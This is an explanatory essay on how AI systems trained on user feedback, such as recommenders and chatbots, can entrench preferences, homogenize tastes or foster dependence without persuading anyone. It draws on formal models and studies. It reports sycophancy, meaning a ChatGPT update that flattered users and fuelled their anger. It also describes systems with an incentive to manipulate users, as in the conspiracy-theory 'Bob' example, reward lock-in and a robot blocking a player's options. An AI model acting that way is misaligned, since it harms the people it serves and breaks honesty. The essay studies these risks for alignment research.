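# Entrenched, Narrowed and Dependent: When AI Trained on User Feedback Influences People Without Persuading Them

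## What are entrenchment, homogenization and dependence?

Many AI systems are trained partly on user feedback. A music service records which songs a listener plays to the end, a shop records purchases, and a chatbot company collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Engineers then adjust the system to get more plays, sales or thumbs-up. This often makes products better, since people mostly play songs they like. But a system can also get more of these reactions by influencing the people who give them.

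Entrenchment makes an existing preference harder to change. Homogenization makes different people's choices, tastes or ways of expressing themselves more alike. Dependence is reliance on a system that a person finds hard to reduce, or that leaves them less able to manage without the system. All three can happen without persuasion, which is the usual public worry about AI trained on user feedback. An example of persuasion is a video feed that leads people towards political views they did not hold before.

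### How a recommender and a chatbot learn from their users

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person out of a collection too large to browse. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that many commercial systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, crude filter then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model gives each candidate a score, which is largely a prediction of how the user will respond to it, such as whether she will click, keep listening or share. The candidates with the highest scores appear on her screen, sometimes after a last pass that breaks up runs of similar items.

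The industry calls these responses engagement. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the normal course of using a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation is loose. For example, when music plays for an hour without interruption, the user is usually enjoying it but is occasionally asleep.

Her responses go into a log that is used in the next round of training. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, divides this feedback loop into three stages: from user to data, from data to model, and from model back to user. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes the loop at the image-sharing site. Engineers trained their first ranking model on logs collected before any such model was in use. Once it was running, the new training data reflected only the images it already ranked highly.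 When they trained another model with the same features on the newer logs, it performed no better than the old one. They suspected that the loop was the cause, and began showing unranked results on a small random share of queries to collect some data from outside it.

A chatbot writes its answers rather than ranking items in a catalogue, and training changes which sorts of answer it tends to write. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. The company takes a model that has already learned from large amounts of data and trains it on examples of ideal responses. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version trained with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and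 thumbs-down. That version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company blamed a combination of changes, but thought that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the problem. It had already conceded in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Sycophancy is the usual name for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

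Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, went further in this direction at Meta. They collected the heart emojis that people left on the Meta AI chatbot's messages and trained a second model to predict how likely a response was to earn one. About one message in a thousand received a heart. They added this prediction to the chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts earned 28% more of them than the baseline. When training favored hearts too strongly, the chatbot kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because users often leave a heart when they end a conversation.

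Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later. They also list other signals a company could train on, including whether the user comes back the next day. If a company trains on hearts again, the new hearts will come from people talking to the model that the earlier hearts shaped, so the chatbot has a feedback loop too.

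### Why a click does not settle what changed

Behaviour is what a person does, such as playing a song, buying a lamp or typing a question. A belief is something the person takes to be true, for example that a certain band has broken up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". Economists often infer preferences from choices, and researchers who study recommenders have adopted this practice. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, complain that the word "preference" has become so vague that it sometimes covers beliefs and moods too.

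People also have preferences about their preferences. Philosophers call these second-order desires or preferences, and Ashton and Franklin call them meta-preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made them central to his account of what it is to be a person in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of someone who wants to want to concentrate on her work. It also describes Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who desires the drug, also desires not to take it, and wants the second desire to win. Ashton and Franklin give milder examples, such as someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out.

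Suppose that ambient music rises from half of a listener's plays to nine-tenths over a year. She may have come to like it more. She may believe, wrongly, that the service has hardly any good jazz. Her tastes and beliefs may have stayed the same while the feed stopped offering her anything else. Or she may have liked ambient best all along, and the system took a year to learn this. The log of plays could be identical in all four cases. Ashton and Franklin similarly argue that when any system retrains repeatedly, it becomes hard to know whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has led them to act in ways that raise its score.

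*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) uses a simulation to show how behaviour can change while tastes stay the same. Each simulated user had a fixed favourite genre, but recommendations based on past consumption still drew users towards the same blockbusters. An observer with only the consumption data might have wrongly concluded that their tastes were converging.

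Real people are less rigid than that. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. So changing what the feed offers can change what the listener does and, later, what she likes.

### The music feed, the shop and the chatbot

The music feed is an example of entrenchment, which can happen in two ways. In the first, the feed keeps the listener's taste the same all year. She would have drifted towards jazz by spring on another service, but the feed keeps offering ambient, she keeps playing it, and she never hears the record that would have got her interested in jazz. In the second, her mild liking for ambient grows into a strong one, and she starts skipping anything with drums. Stray and colleagues describe a suspected loop in which a user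 picks certain items, the recommender narrows its output to match, and the narrower output pushes her preference further in the same direction. Several simulations have produced this effect, but Stray and colleagues report that the evidence from real platforms is mixed.

A researcher can detect intensification by comparing the listener's taste in January with her taste in December. If her taste has been held still, there is no difference to find, so the researcher has to compare her December taste with a baseline, the taste she would otherwise have developed, which nobody observed.

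Entrenchment often comes with narrowing, a fall in the range of things one person chooses or likes, but the two are different. A listener who plays a single band for a month and then moves on has narrowed for a while without becoming entrenched.

Homogenization occurs in the shop when customers who used to buy different coffee, lamps and phone cases come to buy the same ones. This can happen even if each customer buys a wider range than before. In an example from *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), four users start with one item each, A, B, C and D, and a recommender leads all four to consume A and B. Each user's range doubles from one item to two, while the group's range falls from four items to two.

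The reverse can also happen. Suppose four listeners each start with all four genres and each end with a different one. Everyone's listening has narrowed, and no two of them still have a genre in common. Holtz and colleagues found a weak version of this among more than 850,000 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. Some saw podcasts picked to fit their music listening, while others saw podcasts popular in their demographic group. With the personalized list, the variety within each person's podcast listening was 11.51% lower and the variety across people was 5.96% higher. Holtz and colleagues do not present the first figure as a causal effect, because it covers only people who streamed at least one podcast and the personalized list led more people to do so.

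Anwar and colleagues put the distinction into two formulas. Place every item on a numerical scale of genre. For each user $j$, let $\mu_j$ be the average genre of what she consumed and $\sigma_j^2$ the variance around that average. Then

$$\text{intra-user diversity} = \mathbb{E}_j[\sigma_j^2], \qquad \text{inter-user diversity} = \mathrm{Var}_j[\mu_j].$$

The first measures how widely a typical person ranges, the second how far apart people's averages lie. Narrowing lowers the first. When customers converge on the same goods, the second falls. Nothing in the definitions forces the two to move together. (The averages do hide things: someone who splits her time between the two ends of the scale has the same $\mu_j$ as someone who never leaves the middle.)

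Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, found both patterns in a single simulation. They started from real records of Amazon purchases and of listening on the music site Last.fm, then simulated two years in which the recommender retrained every month. Each simulated listener's plays became more concentrated, while the overlap between different listeners' artists hardly changed and, if anything, fell slightly. The simulated shoppers' purchases also became more concentrated, but the shoppers grew markedly more alike too, especially when they followed recommendations more often. This individual narrowing followed a similar course however often people took the recommender's suggestions, which is a reason to be careful about blaming the recommender for it.

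Unlike entrenchment and homogenization, dependence need not involve a person's tastes. A woman might start by asking a chatbot to check her emails. A year later she writes none without it, consults it before any difficult conversation with her sister, and is stuck when the service goes down. Her likes and opinions may not have changed, but she has lost some ability, or stopping has become harder. The reliance can also be emotional. OpenAI named emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns raised by its sycophantic update, and Kanwal and Tran point to people who lean on chatbot therapists and romantic partners as primary sources of support. Engagement figures are little help in spotting dependence, since they don't distinguish a user who returns because yesterday's advice was good from one who returns because she can no longer write a letter.

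### Influence on someone who stays put

People usually think of manipulation as one party changing what another thinks, wants or does. Definitions are disputed, but those used by writers on recommender systems also tend to involve change. Ashton and Franklin suggest that manipulation might be the deliberate change of a person's preferences by an outside party. Stray and colleagues associate the word with unwanted changes in attitude or behaviour, intended or not.

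Neither description is a good fit for the listener whose taste the feed kept from changing. Her preference is the same as before, she enjoys the music, and she would say in a survey that she was satisfied. A good record-shop clerk who knew her taste would also have sold her another ambient album, and most people would call that service. It is not obvious that she has anything to complain about.

If a listener wants to broaden her taste and the feed gets in the way, the system may, as Ashton and Franklin describe it, trap her in a preference state that she does not want. The case is harder if she has no such wish, perhaps because she has never heard enough jazz to form one. Her preference may then be what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one that someone forms by adjusting her wants to the options on offer. If it is, it is hard to know how much weight her contentment should carry.

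Arguments about such cases tend to conflate three questions. The question of incentive is whether the system would score better in training if the outcome came about. The question of effect is whether the outcome happens to real people and whether the system causes it. The question of legitimacy is whether causing it would wrong anyone.

A recommender can homogenize what people see without being rewarded for it. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives an example of two film viewers with different tastes. Early ratings make it look as though both like dramas. The recommender keeps offering them dramas, so it never collects the ratings that would tell the two apart, and their recommendations converge. This happens because of a mistaken inference; nothing in the example rewards the system for making people alike. A system can also have an incentive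 to produce an effect and fail to produce it. A music feed might score better if its listeners' tastes never changed, but be unable to prevent change because they also hear music at friends' houses and in films. Dependence can also be legitimate. A man with severe dyslexia may depend on a chatbot for every letter he sends and have good reason to be glad of it.

So evidence on one question does little to answer the others. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update is evidence about incentive, since it indicates that thumbs-up ratings can reward agreeable answers. It doesn't measure whether users became more set in their views or less able to do without ChatGPT. The Spotify experiment is evidence about effect, but only on behaviour, because it recorded two weeks of streams. Stray and colleagues consider the effect of recommenders on preferences a major open problem. The experiment also doesn't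 settle whether the influence was legitimate, since someone could accept all its results and still think that the subscribers simply got podcasts they liked.

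## Why would training on user feedback reward these outcomes?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks a social media algorithm trained to get as many clicks as possible would do better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than just to show people things they like to click on. The algorithm can nearly always find something that a predictable person will click on. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so he expects this kind of training to push people towards the extremes.

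The argument doesn't depend on extremism. Suppose a listener is equally likely to want ambient, jazz, folk or metal on any given evening. A music feed that has to guess will be right one evening in four. If she comes to want ambient on nine evenings out of ten, the feed can be right 90% of the time by always playing ambient. So a score based on plays can reward narrowing. It can also reward entrenchment, because a feed that is already right 90% of the time will do worse if she gets curious about jazz. Homogenization doesn't follow so directly, because a listener who only wants ambient and a neighbour who only wants metal are equally easy to predict even though their tastes differ.

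Russell wrote as though algorithms were already doing this. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, an April 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage and is sceptical. It accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people in this way. But it argues that making people more predictable is hard, so for the algorithms of the day, noise and the easier gains from serving people's existing tastes would probably swamp any benefit. The post also distinguishes changing what someone wants from telling her something new. If YouTube introduces her to a channel, she may click on its later videos simply because she now knows it exists.

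### Changing people's interests, or changing which people stay

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) generalize Russell's point in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. If a recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, its score can rise because its predictions improve or because its users become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call any change that an algorithm causes in its own future data "auto-induced distributional shift". Such changes can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prompts drivers to brake and so prevents the crash it predicted.

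A recommender can make its users easier to predict by changing individual users' interests. For example, people who have seen a fake news story tend to find it more credible, and presumably take more interest in similar stories. It can also do so by changing who uses it. A media outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. This makes the recommender more accurate without changing any reader's mind.

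Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site on which both things happen. Whenever the recommender put an article in the top position, the user's interest in that topic rose. Users also became more or less likely to come back, depending on how much the top article interested them. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up the whole audience. The researchers built these reactions into the simulation, so it isn't evidence that real readers behave this way, but it does show how training could reward homogenization after all. It also shows why homogenization could be easy to mismeasure. A researcher who compared January's audience with December's would see tastes converge, even if much of the convergence came from people leaving.

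### A formal model of changing preferences

Whether a system gains by changing a person depends on which of her preferences are used to score it. She could judge each recommendation as it comes, or all of them could be scored by the preferences she has at the start or at the end. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a framework for comparing these options.

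They start from the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model in reinforcement learning. An MDP has four parts:

- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, which for a music feed might include the time of day and the last few songs;
- a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, such as the songs it could play next;
- a transition function $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state;
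- a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, which scores each step, for example with 1 if the listener plays the song to the end and 0 if she doesn't.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon.

An MDP has a single reward function that never changes, which makes it a bad model of a listener whose tastes do. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

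$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

The new part is $\Theta$, the set of cognitive states the person could be in. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same jazz track could earn 1 from her in one state and 0 in another. The transition function becomes $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so an action can affect both what happens next and what she will think of it.

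A person's cognitive state includes anything about her that affects her evaluations, such as her beliefs, emotions and preferences. Carroll and colleagues lump these together because existing methods for learning rewards from feedback can't separate them. A listener who wrongly comes to believe that the service has no good jazz has therefore moved to a new $\theta$, even if she likes jazz as much as ever.

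In an MDP, "total reward" has one meaning. In a DR-MDP someone has to choose which $\theta$ scores each step, and three natural choices are

$$U_{\text{current}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The current-preference objective scores each song by the listener's tastes when she hears it. The initial-preference objective scores the whole year's songs by her tastes in January, and the final-preference objective scores them by her tastes in December. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all and find a fault in every one.

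Each of these three roughly corresponds to a way people already train systems. Engineers who train a recommender with reinforcement learning generally reward it for clicks as they happen. Each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, so this is current-preference scoring. A developer might instead collect feedback, fit a reward model to it, and then train a system against the frozen model, which on one interpretation is initial-preference scoring. Standard chatbot training is closest to final-preference scoring, because raters compare responses after reading them, when a response may already have flattered them or hidden something from them.

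### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is a man called Bob. At each step, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state if the system does nothing. In his natural state, Bob assigns −100 to being shown conspiracy theories and 10 to the system doing nothing. As a conspiracy theorist, he assigns 100 to being shown them and −100 to the system doing nothing. Over ten steps, these values produce the following totals.

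| Whose preferences score each step | Natural Bob, always shown theories | Natural Bob, left alone | Conspiracist Bob, always shown theories | Conspiracist Bob, left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at that step (current) | 800 | 100 | 1,000 | −10 |
| Bob's at the start (initial) | −1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Bob's at the end (final) | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

If Bob starts in his natural state, the current-preference objective rewards turning him into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 on the first step, when he still hates what he sees, but earns 100 on every later step, so changing him is worthwhile for any horizon longer than two steps. The final-preference objective rewards it even with a horizon of one, because it doesn't count his original objection. Carroll and colleagues give a less extreme example in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future order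 for unhealthy food. If the assistant's training maximizes her future satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries about her health, so that she ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied.

The initial-preference objective leaves Bob alone if he is in his natural state when the developer collects his feedback, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system scores best by keeping him one. It has to work at this constantly, because Bob would return to his natural state if it did nothing. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how the person would have changed if the system had done nothing. By that definition, the system influences Bob at every step, even though he ends with the preferences he began with, like the listener whose taste the feed kept from changing. If chance returned Bob to his natural state halfway through, the highest-scoring policy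 would be to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist over his current objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

The current-preference objective also favors keeping this second Bob where he is, which scores 1,000 points, compared with −10 for moving him. So the same click-based training can move a person at first, then entrench him once he reaches a state that earns more points.

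Carroll and colleagues imagine a less sinister-sounding case of lock-in, in which a therapy chatbot's reward model is based on the preferences a user called Charlie had when he endorsed some unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own.

Collecting fresh feedback and retraining may not solve the problem, because the feedback comes from a person whose preferences the system has kept from changing. If a developer asks Bob again after a year of conspiracy theories, he will say that he wants more of them. The new reward model will accurately reflect his current preferences and will reward the same policy as before.

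Faster updating does help in a model by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Each simulated user has an assistant that keeps a picture of her values. Conversation with the assistant pulls her towards that picture with strength $\alpha$, the picture catches up with her at rate $\lambda$, and the changing world around her pulls her towards new values with strength $w$. For a single user, if the world changes at a steady velocity $v$, her values end up trailing behind it by

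$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\, v.$$

With the default simulation settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$), she trails by $40v$. Without any pull from the assistant, she would trail by $20v$, so the assistant doubles the lag. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to $24v$.

The two results are compatible. The user in this model always feels some pull from the outside world, so the assistant learns something from each update about where she is heading. Nothing pulls Bob away while the conspiracy theories keep coming. Neither paper has data on whether real users are more like her or Bob. Tomašev and colleagues also assume that assistants pull people towards their past values, whereas in Bob's case an optimal policy would produce the pull.

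A system can also entrench a preference by keeping someone away from the experience that would change it, as when the ambient listener never hears the right jazz record. Carroll and colleagues describe a variant of the video game *Overcooked* in which a human and a robot make onion soup together. At first the human enjoys only delivering finished soups, but he comes to like whatever task he does. At one point he wanders past the onions and could raise the team's score by carrying one back, with almost no extra effort. But he would then start to enjoy handling onions and want to play differently, and the team would do worse by his initial preferences. So a robot trained on those preferences has an incentive to stop him from using the onion.

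The same game gives a robot trained on his current preferences a reason to change them. Every soup takes three onions and only one plate, so a person who likes carrying onions can do what he likes more often than one who likes carrying plates. The robot could block the plates until he gives up and starts carrying onions, which he would then learn to like. This resembles an adaptive preference, since he ends up wanting what the robot left available.

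Initial-preference scoring can still lead a system to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant encourages him, he becomes one and finds that he hates it. Being a poet scores highly under his original preferences, so the highest-scoring policy is to make him one and keep him at it, which leaves him unhappy and with different preferences. Krueger and colleagues make a related distinction between a system with no incentive to change people's preferences and one with an incentive to preserve them. They think the former is often better, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence.

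None of this shows that influencing Bob is wrong. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for another example, in which Diana is lying tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once it has nudged her into exercising, she is full of energy and glad of the nudges. Many people will think the system should leave Bob alone but should at least sometimes nudge Diana, even though the two cases are mathematically identical.

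### How far ahead the system plans

Bob's case already shows that an incentive can depend on the horizon. A second example, with invented numbers, applies this to narrowing. A user with broad tastes clicks on half of what a recommender shows her, so over $H$ steps it can expect $0.5H$ clicks. Suppose that it shows her repetitive items instead. She finds them dull at first and clicks with probability 0.4 on each of the first two steps. By then her tastes have narrowed to fit, and from the third step on she clicks with probability 0.8. For a horizon of at least two steps, the expected total is

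$$0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8(H - 2) = 0.8H - 0.8.$$

With a horizon of two steps, narrowing her tastes yields 0.8 clicks, compared with 1 for not narrowing them. With three steps, narrowing yields more, 1.6 clicks compared with 1.5, and with thirty it yields 23.2 compared with 15. The number of clicks lost by narrowing is fixed, while the number gained grows with every further step. These totals don't depend on whether she is happier with her new tastes.

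Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of DR-MDPs, in which the person has two possible cognitive states, actions have certain effects, and the change from one state to the other is irreversible. If the system can get more reward per step on average after the change than it ever could without it, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy under the current-preference objective causes the change. In the example, 0.8 is more than 0.5, so narrowing is optimal over a long enough horizon, however much reward the system loses at the start.

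This suggests that designers should keep horizons short, which does remove some incentives. If a kind of influence takes ten steps, a system that optimizes over five steps can't carry it out during training. If the influence is possible but lowers reward at first, as with narrowing, a short horizon may end before later rewards make up for the loss.

A clickbait headline earns a click now, but the disappointed user trusts later recommendations less. A system with a one-step horizon will choose the clickbait because the total it maximizes excludes the later loss of trust. With a longer horizon, the total includes that loss, and honest headlines score higher. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its tests were successful.

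Changing the horizon can therefore remove one incentive and create another. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose engineers lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait, but in doing so give it an incentive to encourage addiction. Dependence on a chatbot could work the same way. Teaching a user to write her own letters reduces a chatbot's future rewards if it is rewarded for every day she comes back, but not if it is rewarded only for the current answer.

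As the planning horizon gets longer, influencing someone can become the better policy and then stop being better. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the reward from influencing someone declines over time. Influence is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but leaving the person alone is better from 16 steps onwards. So neither longer nor shorter planning is safer in general.

### From an incentive to actual behaviour

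A system may never learn to influence people, even when doing so would raise its score. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour. A recommender might fail to pursue a revealed incentive because working out how to change people is too hard, or because it gains more from better predictions. (This is close to the objection on the Effective Altruism Forum.) The usual way to hide an incentive is to reward the learner only for immediate results.

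Training a learner only on its immediate reward does not always hide the incentive to increase later rewards. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point on the next step. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training almost none did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners then often cooperated. Each one still trained on its immediate reward, but those that happened to have cooperated earlier were scoring higher as a result, so they were less likely to be replaced.

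Selection of this kind isn't necessary. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it was often also receiving the benefit of having cooperated one step earlier. Its estimates attributed some of that benefit to the current action.

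In their simulated news site, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner and also made users' interests shift faster and further. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that a weak system may be harmless partly because it is weak. The users were invented and changed their interests by fixed rules, so the 60% figure has no meaning outside the simulation.

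Companies may do something similar to population-based training by hand. If engineers run several versions of a feed and keep the one that still has the most users after a month, they select for effects that last a month, even if each version was trained only on immediate clicks. The choice of signal can also favor lasting effects. Users gave Meta's chatbot heart emojis for single messages, a very short horizon, but the researchers had chosen hearts partly as a sign that new users would stay.

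Some developers have used methods that plan ahead more directly. Besides YouTube's work on longer horizons, Carroll and colleagues cite a short-video service that used reinforcement learning to improve user retention. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* mentions a Facebook experiment that used deep reinforcement learning to adjust notifications. Using this method suggested at least some short-term planning, but it was unclear whether a method with no planning would have done as well.

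Discovering that a user is worth more once her tastes are narrower is much harder than planning for retention. The system has to try the influence, keep at it through the early losses, and distinguish the later gain from everything else that affects her clicks. In the worked example, the gain after three steps is only a tenth of a click. Carroll and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether real recommenders trained with reinforcement learning find harmful long-term strategies. They treat two examples of undesirable influence as already documented, clickbait and sycophancy, and a system can learn both without planning ahead.

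## Compared with what is an unchanged preference influenced?

If a listener's taste stays the same over a year with a feed, whether the feed entrenched it depends on how her taste would have developed otherwise. She could have had no feed, a different feed or a feed that picked songs at random. Keeping her taste the same can count as influence under one of these comparisons but not another.

### Influence as a departure from the natural course

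To say that a system influenced someone, Carroll and colleagues write in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, one has to answer the question "relative to what?" Their own answer, a system that does nothing, has an exact form. Let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the inaction policy, under which the system never acts. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of cognitive states that a person goes through. When the system does nothing, some sequences are more likely than others, and this probability distribution is the person's natural reward evolution. A policy $\pi$ influences her reward function if it leads to a different distribution:

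$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

So a policy that keeps someone constant, like the one that locked Bob in, influences her only if she would otherwise have changed.

The definition compares whole sequences, so a feed can influence a listener without changing where she ends up. If she would have spent the summer on jazz and then gone back to metal, a feed that kept her on metal throughout has influenced her. The definition also compares probabilities, not averages. Suppose that without the feed she would be equally likely to end the year playing 50% metal or 90%. A feed that reliably keeps her at 70% influences her, although 70% is also her average without it.

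The system also doesn't have to gain anything from the change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. They say this objective creates an incentive for influence if random actions happen to alter how people's preferences develop. Earlier work would have called that influence an accidental side effect.

The definition does seem to miss one kind of entrenchment. Suppose nothing would have tested the listener's taste this year, with or without the feed, but the feed has made her so set in her ways that she won't enjoy next year's great jazz record. Her preferences follow the same course this year either way, so under the definition the feed doesn't count as influencing them until the record comes out.

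### One listener, three measurements

Suppose that metal makes up 70% of what a listener plays in January, and that her plays accurately reflect her taste. With no recommender, she would drift to 50% by December. With a recommender that picked songs at random, she would drift to 60%. With the actual recommender, she stays at 70%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Baseline | Metal in December under the baseline | Measured influence of the actual recommender |
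|---|---|---|
| Her taste in January | 70% | 0 points |
| A random recommender | 60% | 10 points |
| No recommender | 50% | 20 points |

All three results are correct. The 20 points are the effect of having this recommender instead of none. Half of that effect comes from the way it chooses songs, and any system that gave her songs, even at random, would have produced the other half. The zero measures how much her preference has changed since January, but it would still be zero if she had been about to give up metal.

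Another baseline could even reverse the direction of the effect. A feed that listed new releases from bands she follows might have taken her to 75%, in which case the actual recommender loosened her taste by 5 points. Such a feed is close to the reverse-chronological feed, which Carroll and colleagues say may be the most common baseline in research on whether social media algorithms amplify content. Other studies in that field have compared an algorithm with a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform.

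### Estimating the year that didn't happen

A company can't repeat a year under different conditions, but it might be able to estimate what would have happened. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose making such estimates before a new recommender goes live.

The log records only which items the old recommender showed and which ones people chose, so the researchers first have to infer preferences from choices. They train a neural network on the log. Given a user's history, the network outputs a probability distribution over what her preferences might be now. A fixed formula called a choice model then converts this distribution into the probability that she picks each item on the next list, with better-liked items more likely. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices in the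 log. The researchers have to supply the choice model themselves, and they think the problem would be too hard without one.

The trained network can then stand in for a user. The new recommender offers a list, the network picks an item, both go into the simulated history, and the process repeats. Averaging over many runs gives an estimate of where people's preferences would end up. For users whose tastes the platform may already have shifted, a variant estimates their initial tastes from their later choices, then simulates a different recommender from that starting point. The researchers found this variant somewhat less accurate.

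The company still needs something to compare the estimate with. The paper doesn't try to define bad changes. It lists a few changes that it treats as relatively trustworthy, which it calls "safe shifts", and flags any recommender whose effects are far from them. One candidate is no change at all, so that users keep their initial preferences. The other is natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes a user would go through if she knew everything in the catalogue and had full control over how her tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers use the changes that would happen with a random recommender, which they also see as an approximation to having no recommender. (For the listener in the table, the approximation is off by 10 points.)

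To measure how far a recommender's effects are from a safe shift, let $u_t$ stand for a user's preferences at step $t$ and $x_t$ for the item she picks. Both are vectors, and $x_t^\top u_t$ is the value she gets from the item. The distance is

$$D(u^{\pi}_{0:T},\, u^{\text{safe}}_{0:T}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

Each term is the item's value by her actual preferences minus its value by the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. If the preference and item vectors have length one, an item's value is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a metal fan picks ten songs that match her taste exactly, so each is worth 1 to her. Without interference, her taste would by now have turned 60 degrees towards jazz, and each song would be worth $\cos 60° = 0.5$. Her distance from the natural shift is $10 \times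 (1 - 0.5) = 5$. Her distance from her initial preferences is 0, because her taste hasn't moved.

### What happened to the simulated users

All the users in the experiments were simulated, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. Carroll and colleagues represented tastes as points on a circle and started users at around 130°. Users whose tastes were near 80° chose less randomly, and those near 270° less randomly still, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The simulation also assumed something like adaptive preference, since users tended to adopt whatever preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. This rule was adapted from an economic model in which people partly choose their own preferences.

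With a random recommender, most users drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon gathered them near 270° instead. A myopic recommender, trained only on users' immediate responses, pushed them in the same direction but less strongly. The researchers then trained a penalized version of each. Its reward gave equal weight to the value of the chosen items by users' current preferences, by their initial preferences and by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. These were the average totals over 1,000 simulated runs:

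| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

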